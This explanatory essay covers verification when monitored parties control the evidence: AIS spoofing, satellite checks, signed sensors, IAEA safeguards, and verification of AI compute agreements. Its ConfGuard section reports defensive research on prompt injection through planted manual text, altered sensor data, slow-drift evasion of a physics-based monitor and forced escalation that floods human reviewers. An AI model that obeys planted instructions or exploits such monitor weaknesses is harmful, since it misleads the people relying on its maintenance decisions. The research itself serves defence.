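Larger commercial ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity and position. The system helps ships avoid collisions, and fisheries researchers and sanctions investigators also use it to track them. But the crew controls the transponder and can switch the signal off or send a false position.

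In April 2023, the tanker New Konk, which has links to North Korea, stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later, its signal placed it off southern China. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) used a satellite image to show that the tanker had never left its original location, where it was preparing to deliver oil in breach of sanctions.

Comparing a ship's reported positions can sometimes reveal a false one. The Russian tanker Pirop transmitted positions about 800 kilometres apart on 27 August 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). A tanker at 15 knots covers only about 670 kilometres in a day, so at least one position was false. This test needs no satellite image, but it doesn't show which position was wrong or who sent it. Someone else can transmit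 under a ship's identity, perhaps to get the owner into trouble.

#### Matching signals with radar

Radar satellites provide a check that doesn't need the crew's cooperation. They send pulses to the sea's surface and measure the reflections, so they work at night and through cloud. AI models can find most vessels longer than 15 metres in the images, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing*.

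The software then works out where each broadcasting ship should have been when the image was taken and pairs the signals with the ships it found. Any ship left without a signal is untracked. If a signal has no matching ship, it may be false, or the model may have missed the ship. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) adds an estimate of each ship's size, which could expose a large tanker broadcasting the identity of a small one. The researchers trained their model on several collections of images because no large public collection combines radar images of ships with their tonnage.

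*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) combined satellite images with ships' signals from 2017–2021 and found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) detected industrial fishing in 47% of coastal marine protected areas in 2022–2024, and 67% of the vessel detections had no public track. The two studies cover different waters, so the lower figure doesn't show that tracking has improved.

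The untracked share reached 80% in the areas with the most restrictive management. A high share does not imply widespread poaching if there are few vessels in total. The Nature Conservancy reports that a study by its own scientists and others found industrial fishing vessels to be rare in fully and highly protected areas. The two studies may also define strict protection differently.

#### Innocent and deliberate silence

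An untracked ship isn't necessarily hiding. Many fishing vessels have no legal duty to carry AIS. Eco-Business' *AI, satellite data reveal true extent of unmonitored fishing, ocean industry* notes that other untracked ships in the 2024 study may have broadcast normally in Asian waters where satellites receive the signals poorly.

Repeated signal gaps from the same ship are better evidence of deliberate concealment than a single gap. *Now you see them* (Adkins, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of cases in which fishing vessels off West Africa appeared to have switched off their signals on purpose. Eleven ships accounted for 73% of the cases, and vessels often disappeared along international boundaries. A faulty transponder could explain one gap but would be unlikely to fail repeatedly at a border. The concentration also makes enforcement easier, because a coastguard can watch 11 ships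 much more closely than a whole fleet.

Radar has difficulty detecting small boats and covers areas less often than AIS, GIJN notes. If a satellite passes over an area once every six days and a ship there stops broadcasting AIS for one day, the satellite has about a 17% chance of catching it. Orbits are predictable, so a careful crew could lower that chance further, much as American counties responded to the published air-sampling calendar.

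Ordinary satellite photographs help, although they need daylight and a clear sky. Adding them nearly tripled the number of vessels that the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch can detect, according to its *Message from the CEO*. Its detailed coastal images come from Planet, the company that withheld pictures of the Gulf after the US government asked it to. A watchdog with several American suppliers could lose them all after one such request. *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company Kpler added daily satellite images from the European company Airbus in October 2026. A watchdog that buys from both Planet and Airbus would be less exposed to a decision by any one government.

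Seabirds are an even more independent source. Researchers fitted some with audio recorders and GPS trackers, then compared the ships they heard with AIS records. Ships not broadcasting AIS signals accounted for about 32% of the vessel-related recordings in the North Atlantic and 12% in the Mediterranean, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Used Seabirds To Track Hidden Ships* (2026). These percentages cannot be compared with the radar figures because birds choose which ships to visit, but captains cannot limit their AIS shutdowns to times when no birds are nearby.

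### What a digital signature proves

AIS accepts whatever position a transponder sends, without any proof of who sent it. A cryptographic signature can supply part of that proof.

A camera with signed capture stores a secret key in a protected chip. When it records a picture, it hashes the file and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A provenance record, which describes where a file came from and how it was changed, can include a signed entry for each later edit.

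A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since a device holding the signing key signed it, but not that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a screen will sign a picture of a deepfake, and an air monitor with cotton in its sampler would sign its low readings. The recorded time and place may also be wrong, because they come from the device's clock and satellite navigation, which someone can manipulate.

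The device may also be compromised. In 2025, a photographer discovered that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign an image that came from elsewhere. Nikon withdrew the certificates it had issued, which protected later users but cast doubt on genuine pictures.

Signing is still useful because it forces the deception to happen earlier. An official with access to an unsigned database can lower a thousand readings without leaving their desk. If each instrument signs its readings, the official has to visit the instruments, steal their keys or tamper with their software. But if one ministry owns all the instruments and keys, it can sign whatever it likes, so signatures from many instruments are no stronger evidence than a signature from one.

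### Seals, cameras and nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem with nuclear material, which sits in buildings that the monitored state owns and guards, so the agency brings its own instruments and sends its own inspectors.

The agency puts seals on containers and equipment. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. The agency also installs cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and the cameras authenticate their images so that the state can't replace the images undetected. Inspectors check the seals, count and measure the material, and take dust samples for analysis in laboratories elsewhere. They then compare the results with the state's accounts.

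Instruments and inspectors make up for each other's weaknesses. A camera records day and night, but it covers only what is in front of it and can't show whether someone replaced a container's contents before it was installed. An inspector can measure the contents and confirm that the camera still points at the right container, but can't see what happens after leaving. The agency also makes unannounced or short-notice visits in some places, which have the same advantage as other random inspections.

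Even if nobody can falsify an instrument's readings, it works only while the host country allows it. In June 2022, Iran began removing 27 of the IAEA's cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Unlike a false reading, the removal was obvious at once, but the IAEA could not force Iran to reverse it.

A state can also evade monitoring by building a second site that inspectors don't know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. Better seals on the declared material would not have revealed this programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places, but only in states that accept it.

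### Checking an AI agent against physics

A watchdog that can't inspect a sensor can still check whether its readings are physically possible. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applied this idea to AI agents that schedule maintenance. Such an agent reads a machine's sensor data, consults the manual and decides how urgently the machine needs attention. An attacker can mislead it by planting instructions in the manual or slightly altering the sensor data.

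ConfGuard adds two checks that run in ordinary software outside the AI model:

- The clock check compares each new estimate of the machine's remaining life with earlier accepted estimates. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one operating cycle per cycle. If an estimate breaks this rule by more than a set tolerance, a person takes over.
- The decision check uses a fixed rule to work out the right level of urgency from the sensor data: maintain now, inspect or do nothing. If the agent chooses a different level, it gets one more attempt before a person takes over.

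In one example, a machine probably has between 42 and 98 cycles left. A planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance, but the agent still truthfully reports 70 remaining cycles. A check of that number alone would find nothing wrong. The decision check rejects the order because the rule requires only an inspection.

#### Why the agent needed both checks

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the system on simulated jet engines with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The table gives the share of successful attacks in 300 trials of each kind.

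| Protection | Planted text | Altered sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions in the prompt | 29% | 54% |
| The same, plus a provenance check | 29% | 54% |
| The same, plus the decision check | 0% | 88% |
| The same, plus the clock check | 26% | 8% |
| The same, plus both ConfGuard checks | 0% | 12% |

Two checks that read the same sensor are not independent, even if their software differs. The decision check alone made the sensor attack more successful. Without the check, the agent sometimes ignored the false data and chose a harmless inspection. When added, the check overrode that choice because its fixed rule used the same false data.

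The 0% for planted text comes from the fixed rule, which overrides the agent's choice of urgency, so it is not evidence that the model resisted persuasion. Planted text could still change other details, such as a part number, and the two ConfGuard checks did little to prevent this. The provenance check, which tracks whether a value came from the retrieved text, stopped all of those attacks but failed against the altered sensor data because that data arrived through the proper channel.

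The clock check was fairly robust even when the attacker knew its tolerance. An attacker with a single attempt could trigger urgent maintenance in only 4.6% of the cases where the engine was healthy. A standard anomaly detector stopped the original sensor attack completely, but an attacker who knew its threshold succeeded in about 50% of those cases.

#### Slow drift and forced escalation

A more patient attacker did much better by moving the estimate a little at a time. It could cause false alarms in 63.8% of healthy cases, because every accepted reading became part of the history used to judge the next one. Anchoring the history to a human inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no anchor.

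The attacker could also stop trying to fool the system and deliberately trigger the clock check. Doing so sent 96.1% of decisions to people. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this is easy to notice, since the clock check escalated only 2.7% of honest readings across the full test data. But a company that only wants to stop a watchdog's software from deciding cases may not mind being noticed. The result is the same as in a flood of decoys, and the researchers have no tested defence. They suggest limiting escalations per machine, which would require a rule for the cases above the limit.

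ConfGuard also assumes that the attacker cannot change the estimation model, the thresholds, the code or the data used to set them. A powerful party could, so a watchdog would have to keep all of these on its own computers, not on the monitored company's. To hold the expected share of false escalations to 5%, ConfGuard also needs at least 19 complete histories from similar machines in honest use. On real data from a Porto metro compressor, which covered only two failure episodes, an attacker could still hide an approaching failure in 18% of the critical cases.

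The method also needs a physical law that limits what can happen. A factory can't emit less carbon than its fuel contains unless it captures the rest, and a tanker can't sail 800 kilometres in an hour, but no physical law limits bribery in this way.

### Estimating the power of Huawei's data centre

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so outsiders can use the heat from a data centre to estimate the most computing it could be doing. International agreements to restrict AI development would need such estimates, because companies and governments may not report their computing power honestly. Researchers already use them to study data centres whose owners publish little.

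In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They bought detailed satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the type, size and number of units, they estimated how much heat each building could remove and therefore how much power its computers could use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for about 286 megawatts. Others on the campus looked nearly identical but had far fewer cooling towers, so they left those out.

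They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. Some cooling fans had coloured "ghosts" in the images, which indicates they were turning, and water vapour rose from at least one tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds that cars stood outside one building. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August 2026.

Finally, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings probably contained. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C has about 76% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips. Together, the chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

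#### Which inputs Huawei could falsify

Nothing suggests that Huawei tried to mislead the researchers. But if an agreement limited computing power, the owner of such a site would have a reason to make it look smaller. Some inputs to the estimate would be much easier for an owner to falsify than others.

| Input | What falsifying it would take |
|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling towers | Installing unnecessary equipment, or finding a less visible way to remove the heat |
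| Moving fans and water vapour | Running the cooling in an empty building, or stopping it when a satellite passes |
| Parked cars | Moving some cars |
| Completion notices and the share of racks in use | A false document |
| Chip performance | A false specification, which a test of one chip could expose |
| Chip sales | False figures that also agree with the records of suppliers and customers |

The share of racks in use is one of the easiest figures to falsify. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the reported occupancy of the surrounding district, which is about 76%. If Huawei's racks were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000. The cooling equipment therefore limits how much anyone could hide by understating occupancy.

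Lying about the type of chip could hide more. The estimate implies that computing equipment uses about 2.1 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100. A data centre full of actual H100s needs only about 1 kilowatt for each, so it could do roughly twice as much computing with the same power, and its roof would look the same from space. To rule this out, an inspector would have to see the chips or have reliable records of where they went.

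Chip sales are a useful cross-check. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and the site would have needed about 11% of them. That share is plausible, but 5% or 20% would be too, so the comparison mainly rules out very large errors.

A good estimate for one site is also little help in estimating a whole country's capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own estimate is over 24 gigawatts, of which the buildings running at Horinger account for less than 1%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone.

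### Verifying an agreement on AI development

Proposals for checking such agreements borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and divides the work into three tasks: checking what declared data centres do, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

The proposals for declared data centres combine inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job and compare the results. These methods can detect different lies. A false log might match the network traffic but not the electricity use, while a rerun could reveal that the chips did not run the declared job. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the power cut and verify that it stays off.

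Inspectors fear that the owner has tampered with the instruments, and the owner fears that the instruments will leak its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a group of AI computers without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used its declared computers, but it doesn't address undeclared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that controls built into hardware are feasible in principle but that some are much less mature than others.

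#### Finding undeclared computers

The hidden sites are the hardest part, as they were in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most data centres above 10 megawatts (enough power for about 10,000 H100s) if nobody tries to hide them. These data centres need large cooling towers, which look out of place on such small buildings. One experimental classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

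At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A group of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't solve the problem either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as one of these containers.

An owner who deliberately hides a site could build a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes a site as powerful as Horinger. One suggested hiding place is under the sea, where water could carry away heat without cooling towers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether this would work at the scale needed to train leading models, and examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site.

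Chip records are a separate source of evidence, much like nuclear material accounts. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site, but it is about 12 times the size of Horinger.

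Tracking new chips should be easier because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and the equipment needed to produce them. If new chips were tracked, a hidden site would have to rely on old chips, stolen ones or a secret factory, and a factory is much harder to hide than a container. But the governments under suspicion would have to cooperate with the tracking, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

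The size of the limit also affects which sources of evidence are useful. One of the eight proposals would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Satellites can't find anything that small, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on chip records, inspectors and people willing to report what they have seen.
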